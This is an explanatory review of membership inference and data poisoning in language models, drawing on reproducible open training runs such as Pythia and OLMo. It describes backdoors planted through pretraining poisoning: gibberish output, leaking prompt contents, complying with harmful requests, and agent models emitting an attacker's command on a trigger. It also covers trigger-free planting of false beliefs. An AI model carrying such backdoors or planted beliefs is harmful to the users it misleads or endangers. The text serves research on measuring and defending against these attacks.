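# Membership inference and data poisoning in language models trained on web text: what small, reproducible training runs have shown

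## The two attacks and how their success is measured

Membership inference and data poisoning are attacks on machine learning models. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out from a trained model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen text in the training data to change what the trained model does. Both matter for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers train these models on text copied in bulk from the public web. Few developers publish that text, so the firmest evidence about either attack comes from smaller training runs that other researchers can repeat.

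### Training on web text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares these probabilities with the token that follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. The first and longest stage of training consists almost entirely of repeating this process over billions or trillions of tokens.

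Two related quantities measure how well a model predicts a text. For a text x of N tokens and a model M, the log-likelihood per token is

L(x; M) = (1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that M gave to the token that in fact came next. Perplexity is exp(−L), so a higher log-likelihood is a lower perplexity. A model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20 on that text. A value above 100 means, loosely, that the average token had a probability below 1%, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) explain in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Training on a text tends to raise its log-likelihood. But a text can also have a high log-likelihood simply because it is easy to predict, as a standard copyright notice is, and much of the difficulty of membership inference lies in telling the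 two cases apart.

Developers train language models in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data and code along with the weights. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of bulk text, then mid-training on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a shorter stage on long documents. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

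### Membership inference

Membership inference came from genomics, where researchers had shown that published statistics could reveal whether one person's genome was among the data, as Wu and Cao (2025) recount in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the attack into machine learning with *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

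Membership inference is usually defined formally as a game, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) sets out. A challenger draws a training set from some source of data and trains a model on it. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an item from the training set (a member) or a fresh item from the same source (a non-member). The attacker may query the model and must say which kind of item it received. Members and non-members must come from the same source, since otherwise an attacker could win by noticing, for example, that the non-members are all more recent.

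The attacker computes a score s(x; M) for the text x and the model M, and declares x a member of the training set if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The simplest score is the log-likelihood of x under M. Better scores correct for how predictable x would be even if M had not trained on it, for example by subtracting the log-likelihood of x under a reference model that did not train on x.

The scores an attacker can compute depend on the attacker's access to the model. A chatbot user sees only the text that the model produces. Some programming interfaces also return token probabilities, which are enough for most of the attacks in the literature. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can compute every probability and inspect the model's internal workings. The usual labels, "black-box" and "white-box", do not describe these levels of access well. The US National Institute of Standards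 and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, but as Wu and Cao remark, somebody who holds the whole training set has no membership left to infer. An outsider who has the weights but cannot see the training data falls in between, in what NIST calls the gray-box range. An attacker may also have a reference model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) treats its closeness to "the same model, trained without this document" as the main difference between a strong attacker and a weak one.

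People might want such a test for different reasons. Shokri and colleagues were concerned with privacy. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals that the person has the disease. Membership is sensitive here because the whole dataset has a sensitive subject. It is seldom sensitive for a public web page in a general web crawl, although crawls also pick up personal information and leaked databases, as Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026) note in the survey *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*. The survey also lists developers of language models among the test's users. They need to know whether questions from a public benchmark got into the training data, because a model that has already seen the questions may be remembering the answers.

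Copyright owners are another group. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) identifies a central question for the courts as what technical evidence could reliably show that a developer trained on a particular work. Courts have not relied on such evidence so far. In the 2025 case over Anthropic's use of books, the court relied on documents and the company's own admissions. The paper also argues that a useful technical test would have to work even on paraphrased text, because a judge cannot see the original corpus and a developer could have paraphrased a work before training on it.

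These users also differ in whether they ask about one document or many. A patient cares about a single record, while a publisher with a catalogue of books or an auditor with a thousand benchmark questions can ask whether the model trained on the collection, and can combine weak evidence from all of it. Banaei and colleagues treat these as separate questions with different standards of proof, and we can infer little about one from results for the other.

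### Data poisoning

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. One possible goal is a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Zhang and colleagues built three backdoors. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat the private contents of its prompt, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. A backdoored model should behave like any other model when the trigger is absent, so ordinary testing has little chance of exposing the backdoor.

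Zhang and colleagues also tried a poisoning attack with no trigger. They trained models on text that consistently favoured one product over another, or that made a false claim about something like the relative length of two rivers. Such an attack affects every user who asks about the subject, and the attacker has nothing more to do after training. With a backdoor, someone must also get the trigger into the model's input. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later input. This may be less of an obstacle when models read web pages and files for their users, since the trigger can be in one of those.

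Poisoning can also make a model worse at everything, for everyone. NIST classes this as an attack on availability, meaning that it denies people the use of the system. It is probably the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, since the damage would show up on standard benchmarks. The gibberish backdoor has a similar name, "denial of service", but it spoils only the answers to prompts that contain the trigger.

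The main studies assume a fairly weak attacker, though how much power to grant is a matter of judgement. In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker can add documents with any content to the pretraining data, up to a fixed budget, but does not know the model's architecture or how it splits text into tokens, and cannot choose when in training the documents appear or control post-training. This is roughly the position of someone who can write on the public web but cannot see inside the company that later copies it. Souly, Rando and colleagues make similar assumptions in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), but they fix the number of poisoned documents (the poison count), whereas earlier work had fixed their share of all training tokens (the poison rate). This change turns out to matter a good deal. In their experiments, 250 documents came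 to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data of their smallest model and 0.00016% of that of their largest.

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. This is not enough on its own, because when the planted behaviour is gibberish, a model that always produced gibberish would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore report two more measures for a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model responds normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a string that only resembles the trigger. For gibberish backdoors, they replace the success rate with a comparison of the output's perplexity with and without the trigger, and count a rise of more than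 50 as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues, who also study gibberish backdoors, instead count the share of responses with a perplexity above 100 under a separate model, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

A success rate depends on how the researchers count successes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies models that can run commands on a computer. The researchers poisoned these models during pretraining so that a trigger would lead them to write a command of the attacker's choosing. The headline success rate for the largest model was 92.7%. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, the researchers drew 32 responses to each test prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 8% would produce such a figure, since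 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. Real prompts will not be so uniform, so the true single-attempt rate may be quite different. For an attacker who can try many times, the any-of-32 figure may be the relevant one. The paper also gives single-attempt rates after each stage of training. It includes the baseline that every such study needs, from models trained identically but without poison, which produced the command 0.0% of the time.

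### Confidentiality and integrity

Computer security distinguishes attacks on confidentiality, which reveal what should stay secret, from attacks on integrity, which make a system act against its purpose. Membership inference violates confidentiality without changing the model, while backdoors and planted beliefs violate integrity. NIST classifies membership inference under "privacy", and notes that machine learning researchers tend to use this word where others in security would say "confidentiality".

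Both problems arise because nobody can read all the training data. At about three quarters of a word per token, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop more than 30,000 years. Developers filter text on this scale with software and look at samples. In their work on poisoning, Zhang and colleagues note that companies often check their post-training data by hand, whereas pretraining data is to some degree unverifiable because there is so much of it. A developer may therefore miss a few hundred malicious pages, a leaked medical file or a benchmark's answer sheet. Outsiders can check even less, since most developers do not let them search the corpus.

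### How often a membership attack is right

At any threshold, an attack can miss members and wrongly flag non-members. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The area under the curve (AUC) that plots one rate against the other summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

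The AUC is convenient but easily misread. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that identifies one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, yet it completely breaches the privacy of the users it identifies. They also give a real example of the opposite, an attack on an image classifier that flags items with a low loss (equivalently, a high log-likelihood). It was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it was most confident about. The attack was good at recognizing non-members but useless for identifying members. They recommend fixing a low false-positive rate and reporting the detection rate at that level, and the field has largely adopted this practice. For language models, a false-positive rate of 1% is a common choice.

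The detection rate still does not tell a user how far to trust a flag. The measure for that is precision, the share of flagged texts that really are members, and it depends on how common members were among the candidates to begin with. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) made an early case for judging attacks this way in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. If p is the fraction of candidates that are members, then

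precision = (p × detection rate) / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

Take an attack with a detection rate of 5% at 1% false positives, and 100,000 candidate texts of which one in 500 is a member. There are 200 members, and the attack flags 10 of them. There are 99,800 non-members, and it flags 998 of those. Of the 1,008 flagged texts, 10 are members, or about 1%. The same attack looks very different when members are common:

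| Members among 100,000 candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 998 | 1% |
| 1 in 20 | 250 | 950 | 21% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 900 | 36% |
| 1 in 2 | 2,500 | 500 | 83% |

The last row matches how researchers usually test. The experiments in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), for example, use half members and half non-members. The top row is also plausible. Using a detection rate of 3.8% measured on a real language model, Banaei and colleagues calculate a precision of 0.8% when one candidate in 500 is a member.

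Carlini and colleagues preferred the detection rate because it does not depend on p, which the attacker often does not know. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, answer that p is usually small in practice, and that an attack which ignores this will mostly flag the wrong people. The detection rate is better for comparing attacks, but a court or a patient would need the precision, which depends on where the attack is used. A flag from the attack above multiplies the odds of membership by five, the ratio of its detection rate to its false positive rate. If company documents already put the probability that a book was in the corpus at 50%, the flag raises it to 83%. For a text picked blindly from a large pile, the flag barely changes the probability.

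Jebreel and colleagues count an inference as reliable only if precision is at least 95%, because below that a person whose record is flagged can plausibly deny that it was in the data. With a detection rate of 5% and one member in every 500 records, this would require a false-positive rate of about one in 190,000. Attackers also have to choose their threshold without knowing which records are members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that a leading attack had perfect precision when the researchers tuned the threshold on the target model itself. When they set the threshold using stand-in models trained by the attacker, false positives appeared, and precision fell to between 25% and 50% in the weakest cases. Most published tests are also too small to confirm a false-positive rate as low as one in 190,000. At a rate of one in a thousand,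 the four test sets in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* allow roughly 79, 28, 15 and 5 false positives, so even the largest contains only about 79,000 non-members.

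## Why small, repeatable training runs help

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need texts that were certainly in the training data and texts that certainly were not. Outsiders can rarely be sure of either for a commercial model. They also lack a second model to compare it with, which is the harder problem.

### The missing comparison

The effect of a text is the difference between a model trained with it and the same model trained without it. Suppose a chatbot gives a high log-likelihood to a paragraph from a novel. The developer may have trained it on the novel, or on reviews that quote the paragraph, or the prose may be easy to predict. Comparing the chatbot with a model trained on everything except the novel would show whether the novel made the difference, but the developer never trained such a model, and nobody else has the data and code to do so. Poisoning raises the same difficulty.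 If a model favours one product over its rivals, the cause could be planted pages or a large number of sincere reviews.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns the comparison into a definition. Let S be a random subset of a pool of texts, and A(S) the model that training on S produces. With log-likelihood as the measure, the counterfactual memorization of a text x is

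mem(x) = E[L(x; A(S)) | x in S] − E[L(x; A(S)) | x not in S]

where E is an average over many subsets and training runs. To estimate it, researchers train many models on random subsets, divide them into those that had x and those that did not, and subtract one group's average from the other's. The same models serve for every text in the pool. *TRAP* (2026) points out that even one pair of models, trained on complementary halves of the data, gives an unbiased estimate, though a noisy one, because the two models also differ in the rest of their data and in the randomness of training. A counterfactual run removes most of that noise by keeping everything the same except the text under study.

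The definition doesn't specify what to remove. If fifty websites carry the same news story, leaving out one copy will change the model very little, even though it has learned the story thoroughly. Someone worried about privacy would want to know the effect of removing all fifty copies.

Someone who downloads a typical open-weight model cannot train its counterpart for comparison. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. None of the 27 they classed as open-weight provided training code or enough information to replicate the data, while all 14 they classed as open-source provided both. The definitions of the two groups account for part of this split.

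### What a repeatable run supplies

Researchers who have the full training corpus can tell which texts are members, meaning texts the model trained on, unless the model trained on only part of the corpus. The standard Pythia models trained on about 300 billion of the 334 billion tokens in the Pile, a public text collection, leaving out roughly a tenth. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) therefore urges researchers to rely on the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model, instead of the corpus alone.

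A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, including the model's initial weights and the order of its data. With the seed, the data order and the training code, researchers can repeat a run with one text swapped for another and everything else unchanged. This lets them train the counterfactual model, the one that would have resulted if that text had been different. To restart a run partway through, they also need the optimizer state, a running record of past adjustments that the program uses to set the size of the next ones. Without it, the restarted run would drift from the original for reasons unrelated to the text.

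Repeating a training run does not reproduce it perfectly, because different chips may round numbers differently and small errors accumulate. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite, releases training states that restore the optimizer, the learning schedule and the position in the data exactly, but its developers do not expect bit-for-bit agreement across hardware. Two runs on the same text will therefore differ slightly, and an experiment has to find an effect larger than that difference.

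Intermediate checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, show when an effect appears and fades. Because the data order is known, researchers can find the step at which the model trained on a text and compare the checkpoints on either side. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found that the likelihood of a batch of text jumps immediately after the model trains on it, and that much of the gain then disappears. Researchers with only the final model could not tell a text that left no trace from one that the model learned and forgot. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) selected its models largely for their public checkpoints and sampled about 20 from each. The checkpoints have to match the published data order, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left out the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters because its checkpoints might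 not.

Repeating a run with other seeds shows how much of a result is chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes nine more times each, giving ten runs per size. Average accuracy hardly depended on the seed, but the models often differed on individual questions. Their agreement on two science benchmarks was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This matters for membership inference, which concerns individual texts. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in the training loss. If those had been the only two runs with poisoned data, a researcher could easily have mistaken the jumps for an effect of the poisoning.

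### Checking that a text is absent

Confirming that a document is a non-member is harder than confirming that it is a member, because a document published last month may quote one from ten years ago. Full-text search over the corpus can find such quotations. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that scales to a trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of search to find passages in a model's training data that match its output.

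Researchers can check that a document is absent from the training data by breaking it into overlapping passages and searching for each one. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of text, covering all the pretraining and mid-training data of OLMo 2, for verbatim overlaps of 40 words or more. They had chosen documents the model was unlikely to have seen, but still had to discard 156. The passage length is a compromise, because short passages match stock phrases and long ones miss lightly edited copies. A search for exact wording can't find paraphrases or translations, so "absent" here means only that the data contains no long verbatim copy.

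### Pythia and the OLMo family

Most of the public experiments use one of two model families. One is Pythia, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built for research on training rather than for the best performance. Every Pythia model was trained on the same data in the same order, so differences between the models reflect their size and the settings that go with it. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite because the first version had inconsistent batch sizes and learning-rate schedules.

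The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) set out to build competitive models and publish everything behind them. With *OLMo* (2024), it released more than 500 checkpoints and tools for reconstructing the data order and seeing what the model read at each step. *Dolma* (2024) describes the model's three-trillion-token corpus, and AI2 also released the curation software. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) present the next generation in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. AI2's OLMo repository lists its checkpoints, data files and a configuration file for each run.

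| | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes (parameters) | Eight, from 70 million to 12 billion | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 7 and 32 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | About 300 billion | 4 to 6 trillion | 5.5 to 5.9 trillion |
| Data released | The Pile, in original and deduplicated form, already split into tokens | Pretraining, mid-training and post-training data | The same, plus the larger pools from which AI2 drew the training text |
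| Checkpoints | 154 per model | At least every 1,000 steps | All intermediate checkpoints |
| Repeated seeds | Ten per size up to 410 million parameters, from PolyPythias | Three for the 1-billion model's mid-training | One pretraining run per size |
| Code and logs | Training code, settings and data loader | Training code, settings and logs | The same, plus code for filtering, deduplication and removing benchmark questions |

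The three mid-training runs of the smallest OLMo 2 model use the same data in different orders, so other researchers can use them to measure seed noise without training models themselves. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues provide samples of 150 billion pretraining tokens and 10 billion mid-training tokens for groups with less computing power.

Other releases have followed. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with checkpoints, data mixtures and code for every stage of a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of which are active for each token. *Hubble* (2025) is a suite built specifically to study memorization.

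### What a run costs

Walsh and colleagues estimate the cost of pretraining with a standard rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best. Ettinger and colleagues achieved 41% to 43% of the maximum. At 40%, the run takes 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours, on one GPU.

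In compute-optimal training the number of tokens rises with the number of parameters, so the cost rises with the square of the model's size. A model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens and 13² = 169 times as much computation. The largest models in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues are of this size. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the costs are roughly:

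| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per run | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²² |
| GPU-hours per run | 83 | 14,100 |
| One run | $170 | $28,000 |
| One run with the text and one without | $330 | $56,000 |
| Five seeds of each | $1,700 | $280,000 |

The speeds reported for AI2's *OLMo-core* training software give similar figures, about 100 and 15,700 GPU-hours. The first is higher than the earlier figure partly because AI2's "1B" model has about 1.5 billion parameters.

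Small models have the advantage in the last row. If results vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, comparing n runs with the text to n without it gives a standard error of σ√(2/n), and halving that error takes four times as many runs. A university group can afford those runs at 1 billion parameters but probably not at 13 billion. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, so they used one. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for the same reason. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think once took 1,024 GPUs about 56 days, or $2.75 million at the same hourly price.

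Putting several experiments into the same run reduces the compute needed for each. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments that together altered 1.8% of the data. By the rule above, this is about 1,300 GPU-hours, or 130 per experiment. Five of the ten were replications of earlier work on memorization, contamination, forgetting and poisoning, and all five succeeded. Because one experiment may disturb another, the researchers tested for interference beforehand with short runs from existing checkpoints and found it negligible. Sharing a run works especially well for membership inference, where thousands of texts can each provide a measurement. A backdoor is a single intervention, so measuring how reliably a model learns it still requires repeated runs.

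### Resuming from a checkpoint or starting from scratch

Developers usually train released models for far longer than is compute-optimal. The smallest OLMo 2 model was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, which would take about 20,000 GPU-hours at AI2's reported speed. Its mid-training on 50 billion tokens would take about 250 GPU-hours. Banaei and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining, so they resumed from AI2's checkpoint and repeated only the mid-training, with their texts inserted. They compared the result with AI2's finished model, so they didn't have to train a version without the inserted texts.

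Biderman and colleagues had used the same method to study gender bias. They took Pythia models of four sizes from checkpoints saved 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished training on it. All four models then gave fewer stereotyped answers on one benchmark, and the largest went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Since nothing else in the data had changed, they could attribute the shift to the pronouns. For the largest model, they repeated 7% of a run that had taken 33,500 GPU-hours on an older chip.

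Researchers can answer only a narrower question with a resumed run than with a run from scratch. The model can already write fluently when it is trained on the inserted text, the learning rate is usually low, and little training follows that could erase the text's effect. The starting checkpoint may also have been trained on the same text already, which is another reason to search the corpus. Researchers have to start from random weights to find out whether a text from early in pretraining still affects the final model, or whether a backdoor forms while a model is first learning to write. At present that mostly means using small models or short runs.

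### How far small-scale results carry over

Small models may behave differently from large ones. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models answer questions better when the relevant terms are common in the training data. The link appeared only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after about 45% of training, so testing only the smaller models would have missed it. A negative result at 1 billion parameters is weak evidence about a much larger model. Positive results are somewhat safer to extrapolate, especially if the effect holds steady or grows across several model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues found that trends in how small models represent language carried over to larger ones, but their largest model had only 410 million parameters.

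The length of training also matters. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model for about seven times the compute-optimal amount and found that it had almost completely forgotten benchmark questions that appeared only a few times. Commercial models often train for much longer. Short runs may therefore overstate how much a model retains from a single exposure, although any model has less time to forget a text that appears late in training.

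Closed developers also filter their data differently, and the risk in practice depends on how likely a text is to get through. Researchers who insert a text directly into the training data bypass the filters, so they measure only its effect once it is there. For OLMo 2, AI2 removed documents with long runs of repeated text, and another developer's filters may catch more or less. Outsiders can rarely check. Of the 27 open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman examined, the purpose of data processing was adequately explained in 14, the methods in ten and the specific techniques in six. Small experiments cannot show how likely a text is to get through a pipeline that has not been disclosed.

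Openness also helps attackers. A published recipe lets them train a reference model close to the target, and a published corpus shows which sources a developer uses and what its filters let through. This hardly matters for membership inference on a fully open model, since anyone can search the training data. It matters more when a company trains an open model further on private records, because the attacker has the exact model from before that training. An attacker planning to poison a closed model's training data could study an open pipeline to guess what the closed one would accept. Defenders can use the same material to measure the attacks and test their filters, and would have little to work with otherwise.

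## Existing membership attacks tested on models with public training data

The membership attacks that take the least compute use only the target model. The attacker scores a text from the model's token probabilities or from text the model generates, without training a second model for comparison. When researchers tested these attacks on open models with carefully matched members and non-members, most did little better than guessing on ordinary pretraining text. The attacks had looked successful before those tests.

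### Scores computed from one model

The oldest attack uses the average loss, which is −L(x; M), and flags texts with a low one. Later attacks try to correct for how predictable a text is, but without a reference model. The zlib attack divides L by the text's compressed length:

s(x) = L(x; M) / c(x)

where c(x) is the number of bytes the text occupies after compression with zlib, a common compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, and because L is negative, dividing by a small c pushes the score down. A repetitive text therefore needs a higher log-likelihood to be flagged. Longer texts score higher, since c is a total and L an average, so the attack works best on texts of similar length.

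Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens. If K is the set of the k% of tokens in x with the lowest probabilities, then

s(x) = (1/|K|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in K

Min-K% is based on the idea that an unseen text will probably contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. For example, suppose sentences A and B each have ten tokens. In A, eight tokens have a probability of 0.5 and two have 0.1. In B, which might be a licence notice with an unfamiliar company name, eight tokens have a probability of 0.9 and two have 0.02. The average log-likelihood is −1.02 for A and −0.87 for B, so the loss attack ranks B as more likely to be a member. With k = 20, Min-K% averages only the two least probable tokens, which gives −2.30 for A and −3.91 for B, so it ranks A as more likely.

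Min-K%++ also takes account of what else could have come at each position. It replaces each log-probability with

zᵢ = (log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. It then averages the lowest k% of the zᵢ. A probability of 0.02 is unremarkable for a surname after "Mr", where thousands of names are possible, but very low for the word after "the United States of".

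The context-aware attack, CAMIA, also uses the order of the tokens. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *OLMO-DETECT* that losses tend to fall as context builds up, and that they fall more smoothly for texts the model has trained on. CAMIA measures the slope of the losses, how much they fluctuate and how many are outliers. It adjusts for the length, variety and predictability of the preceding text and combines the results into one score. In a supervised version, the attacker fits a classifier to these measurements using texts whose membership is known.

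All of these scores require token probabilities, but the n-gram coverage attack needs only generated text. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a document, collects many continuations, and measures how much of the real continuation they reproduce, counted in n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). High coverage suggests that the model trained on the document.

### How the early results came apart

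WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark from 2023, treated Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as members and articles written after the start of 2023 as non-members. The labels were sound, but the two groups also differed in subject and style. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs in a text and not the language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classifier identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack proposed on the benchmark. A good score on WikiMIA was therefore no evidence that an attack had detected anything in the model. Other researchers had also used dates to build benchmarks from Stack Exchange posts and Chinese patents.

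In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia models and avoided the problem of dates by taking non-members from the part of the Pile that EleutherAI had held out of training. Most attacks then performed close to chance. A likely reason is that pretraining goes through an enormous amount of text only once or twice, so any one passage has little effect on the model. Fine-tuned models are much easier targets. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) used the base model as a reference and detected 66% of members at a 1% false positive rate in a small model fine-tuned for three passes over its data.

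Many held-out texts in the Pile overlap with training texts. Duan and colleagues' benchmark, MIMIR, removes the non-members that overlap most, but this makes the remaining ones unusual. Meeus and colleagues later found that a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 in separating members from non-members on some of MIMIR's splits. Wang and colleagues explain one way the two groups can come to differ. If two nearly identical copies of a rare document both fall in the training part, deduplication removes one of them, but if both fall in the held-out part, both survive, because MIMIR compares held-out texts only with the training part. Near-duplicates therefore become more common among non-members. Deduplicating the whole corpus before splitting it would prevent this, but only the developer can do that.

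### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

Public checkpoints make it possible to draw members and non-members from the same pool. The developers of Pythia and OLMo shuffled their data before training, so the texts used before and after a checkpoint differ only by chance. Wang and colleagues attacked each model at a checkpoint, using texts from before it as members and texts from after it as non-members. For Pythia they used step 97,000, shortly before the first pass through the deduplicated Pile ended at about step 98,500. For the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo they used step 400,000 of the 452,000 in its first pass. The non-members had to come from the first pass because the second repeats texts the model has already trained on.

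As a check, classifiers were trained on four representations of the text, from word counts to the output of a small language model, without access to the target model. Their AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.51. Six of the attacks, including average loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++, did no better, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. On OLMo, five attacks had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.521. The standard error was about 0.013, so none of these results differs reliably from 0.5. The best detection rate at 1% false positives was 2.5%, on the smallest Pythia model, and the same attack detected only 0.6% on the largest.

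This is the cleanest comparison so far, but it is a hard test. The members came from the whole run up to the checkpoint, so the model had trained on most of them tens of thousands of steps earlier and had plenty of time to forget them. Members from the last few hundred steps would probably be easier to detect. The developers had also cut the text into fixed-length chunks before shuffling, so part of a long document could be a member and the next part a non-member. With 1,000 texts in each group, the experiment could easily miss a true AUC of 0.52. A weak signal may still exist. Wang and colleagues note that attacks that train many reference models have found one in pretraining data.

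### OLMo-Detect

Unlike MIMIR and CheckMIABench, OLMo-Detect covers the later stages of training. Shi and colleagues released it in October 2026, with nine domains from the pretraining, mid-training and post-training of OLMo 2. Each domain has about 217,000 tokens of member text and as many of non-member text, in groups of roughly 110 to 1,040 texts.

They chose the non-members first. For academic papers, for example, they used files that AI2 had held out of training. For web pages, code and Stack Exchange, where AI2 had kept only texts above a quality threshold, they took non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it. They then discarded any candidate non-member if 20% or more of its 13-grams appeared in the full training data. MIMIR's filter had allowed up to 80%. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of 5.3%. Two domains, arXiv papers and a collection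 of proofs and code, had no candidates left, so they dropped both.

A program selected matching members by repeatedly swapping training texts in and out of a group. The swaps brought the group's word frequencies and dates as close as possible to those of the non-members, with the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens. A bag-of-words classifier could not tell the resulting groups apart, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52 in every domain.

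This check cannot rule out every difference between members and non-members. Shi and colleagues applied the overlap filter only to non-members, so members may contain more stock phrases that recur across the corpus. A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and might miss these phrases, but a language model would predict them easily, which would make the attacks look slightly better than they are.

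Fifteen unsupervised attacks, which need no labelled examples, had an average AUC of 0.58 on instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models of four sizes. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, did best with 0.68. The n-gram coverage attack was not tested. The most similar attack tested was Guided Instruction, which prompts the model with the name of the dataset and the start of a text, then compares the model's continuation with the real one. The figures below are averages over the four model sizes, and the last column gives the detection rate on pretraining data at 5% false positives.

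| Attack | AUC, pretraining | AUC, mid-training | AUC, post-training | AUC, overall | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 9% |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 13% |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 10% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 8% |
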